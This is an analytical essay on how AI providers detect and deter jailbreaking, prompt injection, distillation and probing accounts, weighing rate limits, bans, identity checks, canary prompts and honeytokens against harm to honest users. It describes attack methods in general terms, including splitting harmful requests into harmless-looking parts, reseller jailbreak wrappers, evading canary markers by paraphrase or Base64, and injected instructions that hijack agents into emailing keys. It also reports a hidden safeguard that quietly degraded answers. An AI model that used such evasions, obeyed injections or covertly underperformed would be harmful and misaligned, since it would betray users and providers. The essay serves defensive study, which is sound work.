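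Anthropic hid one safeguard when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. The model gave less effective help with developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that national security was part of the reason for its restrictions. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time, whereas Anthropic said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives.

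A narrower safeguard has the real advantage of affecting fewer honest users, but the few it catches get a worse answer and have no reason to distrust it. Even a visible fallback caused trouble for people measuring Fable 5's abilities. As *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch to the weaker Opus 4.8 in a log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. If the safeguard had been hidden, they could have published wrong results without knowing it.

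Users also need a notice because they may not have typed the text that caused the block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user who knows about the block can remove the file that caused it or complain. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks people who report a mistaken block to include the exact safety message, which they couldn't do if the block came without one.

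The same notice also helps attackers. Anthropic tells users that editing a message before retrying often helps, and attackers edit their messages too. Naming the policy area probably adds little for an automated search that can work with only a yes or no. It may help a human attacker more, because they no longer have to guess which part of the request caused the problem. Honest users often can't fix the problem without the explanation, so withholding it seems unwise unless the provider has evidence that doing so slows attackers.

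Delays reveal less and only make honest users wait a little. OpenAI may hold back a response while it runs further checks on a user who might be breaking its rules. If these checks add ten seconds to half of an attacker's 660,000 queries, sending the queries one at a time takes an extra 38 days, but sending 100 at a time takes only about nine extra hours.

Anthropic has also started to charge for some blocked requests. In June 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) said that customers would pay nothing for a request blocked before any output. Anthropic now charges for such requests if they concern biology, frontier model development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose these areas because its classifiers make few mistakes there.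 Blocked cybersecurity requests are still free.

At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens costs half a cent. An honest user would barely notice a few of these charges, but 330,000 blocked requests would cost an attacker $1,650, which would take more than three months to spend under a $500 monthly cap. That is still cheap for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's guide includes no figures on whether attackers now send fewer requests.

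### Limits that tighten after flags

A provider can leave its limits loose until an account looks suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block a single user if the business that serves them attaches an identifier to each user's requests. If it suspects hacking, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a whole organisation that doesn't use these identifiers.

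Some searches can finish before the seven-day deadline. For example, 100 accounts each sending 1,000 queries a day could send 660,000 queries in 6.6 days. The errors might disrupt the search sooner, and OpenAI can act faster when it is confident that someone has broken its rules.

The warning may deter some people because they learn that someone is watching. A hobbyist who values their account has a good reason to stop, but an attacker with 99 other accounts can use the warned one less and continue on the rest. Providers' ability to link these accounts matters more than the exact limit on each one. OpenAI's guide doesn't include figures on how many people stop after a warning, which would be the most direct evidence of deterrence.

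### Patching what the search finds

Rate limits slow the search for a jailbreak, and fast patching reduces how long the attacker can use it. If a jailbreak costs $15,000 to find and works for 30 days, the attacker pays $500 per day of use. If the provider patches it after two days, the cost rises to $7,500 per day.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a provider could learn from a single example. They started with one successful attack from each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote many variants of each attack, and the researchers trained an input classifier to block them. This cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240. Against altered versions that the classifier hadn't seen, the factor was more than 15. Without the variants, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with about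 1.3% when the researchers used the most variants. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

The experiment used models from 2024 and assumed that the provider could recognise successful jailbreaks after the fact. A jailbreak may work for much longer if the attacker uses it rarely and tells nobody. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm, since the patch comes after the harm is done. Rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges over days or weeks.

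A more recent case shows how patching can inconvenience honest users. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by June 30 the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The public couldn't have used the technique for most of that time, because US export controls led Anthropic to suspend the model on June 12. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic can loosen a classifier later, as it did with Fable 5's biology safeguards, which it says now block far fewer harmless biology requests than they did at launch.

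Patching works less well against automated searches. AISI warns that its method is a general way to find jailbreaks, so if one jailbreak is blocked, an attacker can run the search again for a few hundred dollars. AISI recommends monitoring across requests, which could detect the search while it is still running. Anthropic and OpenAI have added defences against this method. Few attackers could have used it anyway, at least at first, because AISI withheld some details, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help.

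### Limiting agents instead of attackers

Account limits affect only the tests an attacker runs before planting a prompt injection. But the business that runs the agent can also cap how many untrusted pages or emails the agent reads during a task, or how many risky actions it takes.

The formula for repeated tries gives a rough estimate of how much it would help to cap the number of pages an agent reads. Suppose each poisoned page has an independent 1% chance of hijacking the agent. An agent that reads 20 of them has an 18% chance of obeying at least one, and an agent that stops after five has a 5% chance. But the cap also makes the agent worse at research, and most of the pages it skips will be harmless. It also does little to stop an injector who reaches many agents at once. If 10,000 agents each read one poisoned page, about 100 of them will obey it, whatever the cap.

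Limits on actions reduce what an attacker gains from a successful injection. An agent that can send only three emails a day to new addresses without asking its user is useless for spam, but one email is enough to leak a password. For payments, deletions and other actions that can do harm in one step, the agent would need to ask every time, and users who get too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

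Restricting an agent's working environment may help more than counting what it reads. VentureBeat reports that the attack that often succeeded through Opus 4.6's graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a constrained coding environment. An injector who knew the target worked in such an environment would have little reason to keep trying, but injectors often can't tell what kind of agent will read their text.

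## Can providers spot probing accounts, and do bans keep them out?

A provider has to pick out a prober's account from millions of others, usually by combining evidence from many requests. After banning the account, it has to stop the prober from returning through another one, which is hardest with groups that open accounts in bulk, steal them or rent access.

### Adding up flags

Honest people set off safeguards too, so a single flag is weak evidence. Suppose an honest customer sends 1,000 requests a month and a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of them, which is the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged. The customer can expect half a flag a month. A provider that banned people after one flag would ban about 39% of such customers every month. If it waited for five flags in a month, the chance of banning any one of them would be tiny:

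```
P(5 or more flags) = 1 - e^(-0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2 + 0.5³/6 + 0.5⁴/24) ≈ 0.00017
```

With 10 million customers, that comes to about 1,700 wrongful bans a month instead of 3.9 million. An attacker who triggers a flag with every second request would reach the limit after ten requests.

The calculation assumes that wrongful flags fall randomly across users, but a toxicology student who sets off the classifier once in every 50 requests would get 20 flags in a month of 1,000 requests. A limit high enough to avoid banning the student would also give attackers more tries per account.

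A provider can also check requests after answering them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's protections against help with weapons. The classifiers that block requests in real time have to be fast and use little compute, but those that search for jailbreaks afterwards can be slower and more powerful. Anthropic expects that a novice building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the slower checks would have time to work.

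Providers can also combine evidence from several accounts. Twenty accounts with four flags each all stay under a limit of five, but if they share a payment card, the provider can treat them as one customer with 80 flags. When Anthropic investigated distillation by DeepSeek, it found accounts with identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Its example of the sort of prompt distillers used tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, and the pattern showed only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

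Distillation is fairly easy to detect with this method because it needs so much traffic, though Moonshot made its campaign harder to recognise by using hundreds of accounts of different types. A jailbreaker with five accounts would leave much less of a pattern to detect.

### From a warning to a police report

Providers often start with a warning. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company warns users if it believes their prompts break its rules. For API customers, the warnings depend on how much rule-breaking it sees across the whole account, so a shop could receive a warning because a few people attacked its customer-service bot. Anthropic can also pause an organisation for unusual activity while leaving its members' own accounts open.

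Repeated violations can lead to a ban, as can opening an account from an unsupported country. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes similar steps and says that staff may review what the automated systems find. OpenAI considers how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before, so it could presumably act on a serious enough first offence without a warning. Both companies accept appeals.

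The last step is a report to the authorities. Such reports are most visible for child sexual abuse material, which AI companies report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent it 15,079 reports, and OpenAI sent 126,597, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. In most of Anthropic's cases, a file matched the digital fingerprint of a known image, and providers rarely have such conclusive evidence of a suspected jailbreak. For the hacking, fraud and other misuse in its September 2026 report, Anthropic says only that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

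### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Checking requests one at a time can fail because each request may look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, all questions that a sports shooter might ask. Criminals also split up their requests on purpose. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking operators who asked ChatGPT for help with malware step by step after it blocked their direct requests.

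To study this, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a well-protected model would refuse and a weak model couldn't answer. They had a language model rewrite a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects to make them harder and more dangerous. They kept a question only if three capable models agreed on the answer, Anthropic's Claude refused it, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 questions on biology. The team made another 15 on cybersecurity. Some of the agreed answers could still be wrong, since three models can make the same mistake.

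The simulated attacker was a small open-weight model without safeguards. It asked a stronger, protected model harmless-looking questions and combined the answers. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly and refused nearly all the rest. The best of four conventional jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and splitting up the questions raised it to 50.6%.

That last figure somewhat overstates the help the attacker got, because the small model can guess. An attacker who knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 50%. Splitting also helped less against models that refused less. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% of the questions when asked directly, and ordinary jailbreaks did slightly better against it than splitting did.

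Brown and colleagues then measured how well a defender could tell the attacker's requests from similar harmless ones. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Llama Guard, a classifier that anyone can download, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these to 0.89 and 0.76, though a real defender would seldom have such well-matched examples.

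The next step was to judge users instead of requests. The simplest way is to read each user's most recent requests, but this fails if the suspicious ones are too rare to appear among them. Brown and colleagues instead keep up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's whole history and show them to a second model, which decides whether the user is hostile. With the trained Llama Guard as the second model, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The history seems to help mainly when the second model is capable enough to see how the requests are related.

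A detector with an AUC of 0.86 still makes many mistakes. The table shows what share of flags were correct when Brown and colleagues set their detectors to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

| Share of a hostile user's requests that are harmful | Correct flags when judging single requests | Correct flags when judging users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
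| 1 in 4,000 | Under 0.1% | 17.4% |

Judging users looks far better in the lower rows, but there is something odd about the right-hand column. The simulated users had made between 10 and 400 requests. If only 1 request in 4,000 was harmful, most of the "hostile" users would have made no harmful request at all, and yet the share of correct flags hardly changes. It may partly reflect how many hostile users the test included. (The paper also lists false positive rates of 81% to 87% for this method. These are simply the share of flags that were wrong, and don't mean that the detector flagged most honest users.)

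The test was also harder than spotting attackers in ordinary traffic, because its harmless users asked parts of questions about hazardous biology, which makes them more like biosecurity researchers than typical customers. A provider should find it easier to tell an attacker from someone asking for recipes, but the results are less encouraging about telling attackers from biosecurity researchers.

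### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

Even a much better detector produces mostly wrong flags if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

```
hostile accounts flagged = 1,000 × 0.90       = 900
honest accounts flagged  = 9,999,000 × 0.001  ≈ 10,000
hostile share of flags   = 900 ÷ 10,900       ≈ 8%
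```

Catching every hostile account would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 9%. To make half the flags correct, the provider would have to cut wrongful flags from one honest account in 1,000 to about one in 11,000. These figures are invented, but a false positive rate of 0.1% isn't unusually high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a rate just below that for the classifiers that protect Claude's reasoning, and says they can still block legitimate requests.

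A provider's flags are more often correct when it searches a group where attackers are more common. If 100,000 of the accounts shared payment cards with strangers, and 500 of these were hostile, the same detector would flag 450 hostile accounts and about 100 honest ones in this group, so 82% of its flags would be correct. But searching only this group would miss the 500 hostile accounts elsewhere.

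Human reviewers have to sort out the rest. At 15 minutes each, 10,900 cases would take about 2,700 hours, or more than a year's work for one person. If the reviewers recognise 90% of the hostile accounts and clear 95% of the honest ones, the provider would ban 810 hostile accounts and about 500 honest ones. That is a big improvement, but the reviewers' mistakes won't be spread evenly. They can easily clear a novelist whose murder plot set off the classifier, but they will have much more trouble with someone testing safeguards, whose requests are the same as an attacker's.

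The 500 people then depend on appeals. Rereading the same log will probably lead to the same decision, so a useful appeal needs new evidence, such as a letter from an employer or a record of flaws the person has reported before. Attackers will also appeal, and some will lie convincingly. A provider can reduce the damage by matching the penalty to how likely the account is to be hostile. An 8% chance might justify a closer look or a lower rate limit, but hardly a permanent ban.

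Automated enforcement can also wrongly suspend many users at once. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI restored access for users it had incorrectly suspended, according to a copy of its status notice in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). The incident lasted less than three hours, but some people seem to have waited much longer to regain access. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a support worker refers to a "mass suspension event" and tells anyone still suspended that they probably need an individual review. The worker also suggests that staff may have decided some appeals before OpenAI rolled out its general fix. In another thread, *Account Deactivated*, a user complains that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation. Forum complaints can't show how common this was, but they do show that an appeal is a weak safeguard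 if reviewers don't know that the system has failed.

### What 11 million bans show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The table compares this with the company's figures for the previous six months and for late 2024, the latter from Anthropic (2025). In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2025).

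| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals as a share of bans | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3% | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6% | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5% | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in six months. Attackers may have become more numerous or easier to detect, but growth in the number of users or a wave of automated sign-ups could also explain the rise. The totals combine every kind of violation. The later totals may also cover more, because the page for early 2025 mentions only the usage policy, while the 2026 page also lists the company's terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

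The figures count accounts, not people. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would appear the same in this table as accounts opened by 24,000 separate hobbyists. Each replacement account that Anthropic catches also adds to the total.

The appeal figures give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans accounts wrongly. At least 42,000 people or organisations had a ban reversed. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the total would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number is probably well below that, since someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal for each one. But some innocent people give up and open another account, and reviewers will have rejected some good appeals. The higher success rate of appeals in 2026 could mean Anthropic made more mistakes or became better at correcting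 them.

OpenAI's public reports on its bans tend to describe individual cases. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers a report in which OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations. Several of the accounts had posed as law firms, a dating agency or American officials. Case reports can explain what the attackers wanted, which a count of bans can't. But the company chooses which cases to publish, and a report that ends with the ban doesn't show whether the people involved soon returned.

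A provider could test whether bans keep users out by measuring how many banned users return and how long they take. It could link new accounts to old ones through payment cards, devices or writing habits. This would underestimate how many return, because the users who hide best would be counted as having given up, but it would still be a better measure of deterrence than the number of bans.

### After the ban

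The distillers that Anthropic reported in February 2026 got around bans by buying access from proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts and spread the traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. MiniMax, one of the distillers, also adapted quickly when Anthropic released a new model, redirecting nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

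Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) describes Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. Such prompts are hard to tell from ordinary use because real people write them for ordinary purposes, and only the route they take to Claude is different.

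Publicly accusing the laboratories doesn't seem to have ended the problem. Anthropic accused seven laboratories in September, including DeepSeek and Moonshot for a second time. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts Alibaba's operation alone at 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the total Anthropic reported for three laboratories in February. The September report covers activity since December 2025, so it may include some traffic already counted in February. Still, there is little sign in these numbers that bans had discouraged the industry.

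Attackers can avoid opening an account by stealing a customer's API key, a string of characters that works like a password for software. Anyone who copies the key can send requests at the owner's expense. Anthropic describes criminals, probably affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, who stole AI keys while breaking into companies and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That is long enough for many of the searches discussed earlier, and every request came from an account with an honest customer's history.

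Stolen and shared access is also for sale. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, describes sellers offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Anthropic pays outside companies to watch black markets for leaked keys, especially those from organisations it has exempted from some safeguards. A provider that finds a key this way can cancel it before anyone uses it, which seems better than waiting for its use to be flagged.

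Other attackers go through a reseller and never deal with the provider. In August 2026, the security company ThreatDown analyzed one such service, Kriminal.ai, which claimed to run its own uncensored model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the site's code listed xAI's Grok as its main model, and that the service added instructions to each request to get around Grok's safeguards. Kriminal.ai also offered Claude for long documents, though the code didn't show where that access came from. Subscriptions cost $12.99 to $99 a month, and customers paid in cryptocurrency without proving who they were.

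In a set-up like this, xAI can't ban Kriminal's users individually. It can close the operators' account, but they can probably afford another. Kriminal claimed more than 2,300 active users. If 500 of them paid the lowest price, the service would take in about $6,500 a month. Suppose xAI closed the operators' account every week and each replacement cost $300, the higher price in the earlier invented example. The operators would spend $1,300 a month on accounts, on top of what they pay for Grok. That would reduce their profits but might not close the business.

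Providers may do better to target a reseller's fixed instructions than its account. If the reseller adds the same text to every request, a provider that knows the text can search for it and recognise the reseller's next account within minutes. The operators would then have to rewrite the text and check that it still worked, which sends them back to searching for a jailbreak. Another difficulty, ThreatDown points out, is that each supplier sees only its own part of the business. The payment company doesn't know what a payment bought, and the hosting company doesn't know what the traffic is for.

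Many people who use resellers aren't criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 "shadow APIs", which claim to offer models such as GPT-5 to people who face high prices, payment barriers or regional restrictions. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. An audit of three of the services found that they often behaved differently from the official versions, and some appeared to supply a different model from the one advertised. A provider that keeps honest users out may push them into the same reseller traffic as attackers, making the two groups harder to tell apart.

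Bans might still work better alongside safeguards that limit what each account can obtain. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut distillers' data harvest by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) credits safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to a Chinese news brief by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*.

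This is the most impressive result so far against large account networks, but it doesn't show that anyone stopped trying. Reuters describes a drop in extraction attempts, but the figure it quotes is for reasoning tokens extracted, which fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Distillers could be making as many attempts as ever and getting less from them. If that continues, some may decide that the accounts are no longer worth buying. That would be deterrence by denial, and the safeguards would probably contribute more to it than the bans.

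### Would identity checks make bans stick?

An identity check lets a provider ban a person instead of an account. If each account requires a passport, an attacker who wants 50 accounts has to obtain or borrow 50 passports. This adds money and time to a search, as in the earlier example. The attacker also risks losing access permanently.

There is little direct evidence of how well this works for AI services. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It didn't say how many fake applications the stricter checks stopped. The checks also burden students and security researchers, who are among the people most likely to test models in good faith.

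Brown and colleagues' method of judging users depends on tracing requests to one person, so they argue that providers may want to make disposable identities harder to obtain. They suggest that providers could build on the identity checks banks must already perform. They also note that opening and rotating accounts can itself create unusual patterns that a provider might detect. They cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, partly through bans, as evidence that closing accounts can help even against skilled attackers. The attackers had divided their intrusions into requests that each seemed plausible on its own. The case shows that a provider can find and interrupt such a campaign, but not how long the interruption lasted.

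Identity checks don't stop someone who uses a stolen key, because the key's owner has already passed the check. A reseller needs to pass only once, or hire someone to do it, and can then serve thousands of anonymous customers. Identity checks would therefore probably work best against an individual who wants a few extra accounts, and worst against the organised groups that Anthropic and ThreatDown describe.

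Everyone who complies with an identity check loses some privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a company that stores passports alongside those conversations is an attractive target for thieves. Some honest users have no suitable document, and others, such as dissidents, have good reasons not to show one. A provider could limit the harm by asking for a document only after an account looks suspicious. In the base-rate example, it would check 10,900 accounts instead of 10 million. About 10,000 of them would still be honest, but showing a document is a smaller burden than losing the account, and many of the 900 attackers might not reply.

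Links through devices and payment cards are less intrusive, since the provider already holds much of the information. Shared payment methods helped Anthropic connect DeepSeek's accounts. But honest users may also share a family card, or a university network address that carries thousands of students' requests. A provider that treats every link as proof could close a whole laboratory's accounts over one student's jailbreak. Attackers with a supply of stolen cards can also avoid the payment link, which is the most useful one, by using a different card for each account.

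Providers can extend these links by sharing what they know. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities, and some of its partners had seen the same distillers on their own platforms. OpenAI also shares findings with partners after some bans. This could limit displacement, because the next company a banned attacker tries might already recognise their cards or network addresses.

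Sharing data also spreads mistakes. If the provider in the base-rate example gave other companies its raw list of flagged accounts, about 92% of the people on it would be innocent, and they might lose access to several services without learning why. An appeal to one company wouldn't necessarily correct the others' records. Sharing only confirmed cases, with an expiry date and a way to withdraw an entry, would be safer. Providers could also share the details of an attack, such as the text a reseller adds to each request, without sharing anything about the person.

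Monitoring reduces users' privacy even when nobody shares the results. Clifford notes that companies can limit this loss by reporting on broad patterns of misuse without having staff read individual users' data. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups millions of snippets of conversation to reveal coordinated abuse. Brown and colleagues point out that its creators published no measurements of how well it does this, and that it isn't meant to judge individual users. A provider may learn from such a report that a new jailbreak is spreading, but it still has to look more closely to decide whom to ban.

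Some business customers go further and sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests after answering them. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but it prevents the provider from comparing a new request with earlier ones. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, and the contract might allow it to keep a count of flags without the text. A count would reveal an account that triggers the classifier every few minutes, but it wouldn't help with split requests, which may trigger nothing. Brown and colleagues' method needs the text of up to 30 requests per user, so under a strict contract, the customer would have to run it on their own systems. If the customer doesn't, nobody will compare the requests made by someone who steals their key.

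## Do canary prompts and honeytokens catch attackers or discourage them?

Bans and rate limits act on accounts, so they miss an attacker who plants a prompt injection without having an account. Canary prompts and honeytokens respond to what the model writes or the agent does, regardless of who caused it. These traps rarely give false alarms when they are well placed. Whether they deter attackers is less clear, since many attackers never learn that they have triggered one.

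### Markers in hidden instructions

Suppose a shop's customer-service bot has hidden instructions covering its greeting, tone and refund rules. The developer can turn them into a canary prompt by adding a random string of, say, 16 letters and digits that the bot never needs to repeat. A program then searches every answer and tool call for the string before it goes out. A match means the bot has almost certainly started to recite its instructions, and the program can withhold the answer, log the conversation or end it. There are about 8 × 10^24 such strings, so no customer will produce the right one by accident.

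The developer can also put a different string in the instructions for each conversation. If someone posts the instructions on a forum with the string still in them, the developer can look up the conversation they came from.

But an exact match finds only exact copies. An attacker who asks for the refund rules in French, or for a summary, gets all the useful information, and the bot's answer is unlikely to include a meaningless code. Even a complete copy can go undetected. *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, a study of how agents leak credentials, mentions that an agent can write the text in Base64, a standard encoding that replaces it with different characters, or release it a few characters at a time over many messages.

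The developer can decode common encodings and join messages together before searching them. Paraphrases are harder to catch because the developer has to compare meanings, which brings back false alarms. If a shop bot's instructions say that customers have 30 days to return a jumper, an honest answer about returns can look very like a leak. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* proposes monitoring the model's internal activity where it processes the secret, before it writes anything, but a shop that rents a model through an API usually can't do that.

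Most jailbreaks don't involve the marker, since someone who wants malware has little reason to extract the shop's instructions. Someone who does want the instructions, and has an answer blocked, learns that copying fails and can try a paraphrase. A canary prompt therefore probably makes a competent prober try a few more times, or doesn't slow them down if it only logs the leak.

### Decoys among an agent's keys and tools

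Honeytokens are older than language models. *PHANTOM* (2026), which describes a way to generate more convincing ones, credits Spitzner with setting out four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Juels and Rivest applied the idea to password databases by adding decoy passwords. A thief who steals and cracks the database can't tell the decoys from the real passwords, and trying a decoy alerts the owner.

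The same trick works on a hijacked agent. Suppose an agent that books hotels can read a folder of company files, and its developer adds a file containing a fake payment-system key that no booking requires. A hotel review contains hidden instructions to collect any keys and email them to an outside address. If the agent obeys, a monitor can detect the fake key in the outgoing email, block the email and record the address, which may later help identify the attacker.

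The developer has to place the decoy carefully, because an honest agent looking for an invoice may open every file in the folder. Sending the fake key to a stranger is therefore strong evidence of an attack, but merely reading it is not. Encoding can hide the key from the email monitor, just as it can hide a canary prompt's marker. But the attacker has to decode the key before using it, and the payment system can also raise an alarm when anyone tries it.

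### What AgentShield caught

Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested three kinds of trap together. They gave agents three fake tools with names that no legitimate task would call for, such as one for exporting all user data. They planted five fake credentials, including an API key and an administrator's password. They also checked the details of each real tool call against a list of approved values, so that the agent could send money only to known accounts and email only to approved domains. The checks run before the tool and add less than 50 milliseconds per call.

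The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents working in banking, messaging, travel and office settings. Rassul and Rashid wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and mixed English and Kurdish. They ran 128 of these on four models in all four settings, for 512 runs per model, and kept the other 48 for testing attackers who knew about the defence.

AgentShield raised an alarm in only 26% to 37% of the ordinary attacks, mainly because the models did not follow most of the injected instructions, which left nothing to detect. When the agent did follow them, AgentShield detected 117 of 129 cases (90.7%) on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. The other two models followed them too rarely for a useful estimate.

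The 100% score on GPT-5-mini needs some caution because Rassul and Rashid report elsewhere that no attack on that model succeeded, also over 512 runs. They may be using a looser definition of success to count the 125 successes. If that definition includes agents that only set off a trap, the 100% partly follows from the definition.

Traps in the strict sense also fired less often than the paper's title suggests. Across the four models, the list of approved values fired 458 times and the fake tools 82 times. The fake credentials never fired in the standard tests, because the simulated agents don't browse the files where someone would keep them, but they fired in separate attacks aimed at stealing credentials. A list of approved bank accounts is an ordinary permission check, not a decoy, and a developer could publish it without weakening it much.

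For false alarms, Rassul and Rashid ran the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks five times each on GPT-4o-mini and got none in 485 runs. They calculate with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.79%. That upper limit leaves room for a lot of trouble. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a day and an injection hijacks one of them. If the traps catch 90% of hijackings:

```
false alarm rate 0.79%:         0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 79)    ≈ 1% of alarms correct
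false alarm rate 1 in a million: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01) ≈ 99% of alarms correct
```

We can't tell from the 485 runs which of these is closer to the truth. For the fake tools, it is probably the second, because an honest agent has little reason to call one. The approved list is more likely to cause trouble, because people often pay new plumbers and write to new clients.

One clear advantage of traps for honest users is that they don't depend on the language of the text. Rassul and Rashid also tried two classifiers that look for injections in the input. ProtectAI's flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish texts and 75% of harmless Arabic ones, while Meta's missed nearly every attack in all the languages tested.

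The remaining 48 attacks covered three levels of attacker knowledge: only that some defence existed, the names of the fake tools, and how all three layers worked. The researchers tried each attack three times in each of three languages.

| Model | Attacks by informed attackers | Succeeded | Succeeded without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 429 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 429 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 432 | 17 | 5 |
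| DeepSeek-V3 | 432 | 24 | 2 |

The seven that escaped used two gaps in the approved list, and Rassul and Rashid think they can fix both. Some of the attacks told the agent that a particular tool was a trap and not to use it, but across all the informed attacks the agents still called the fake tools 87 times. An injector steers someone else's agent through a few lines of planted text, so an injector who knows about a trap can't be sure the agent will avoid it.

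An attacker who needs only approved tools and approved recipients can avoid every layer, for example by having the agent email a harmful message to an existing contact. The attack prompts were handwritten, and an automated search might find more gaps. Small models from 2024 and 2025 may also react differently from the agents of late 2026. The results show fairly good detection of hijacked agents on one benchmark, but they can't show whether an attacker would have given up, because the attacks were scripted.

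### Answers that only look like a jailbreak

A decoy can also be a convincing but useless answer, which may stop a jailbreaker who would try again after a refusal. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a system that uses such decoys against attacks that build up over several messages, such as repeated attempts to make a model defame the American president. Four specialised AI agents detect the attack, mislead the attacker and contain the damage, increasing the deception as the prompts become more forceful.

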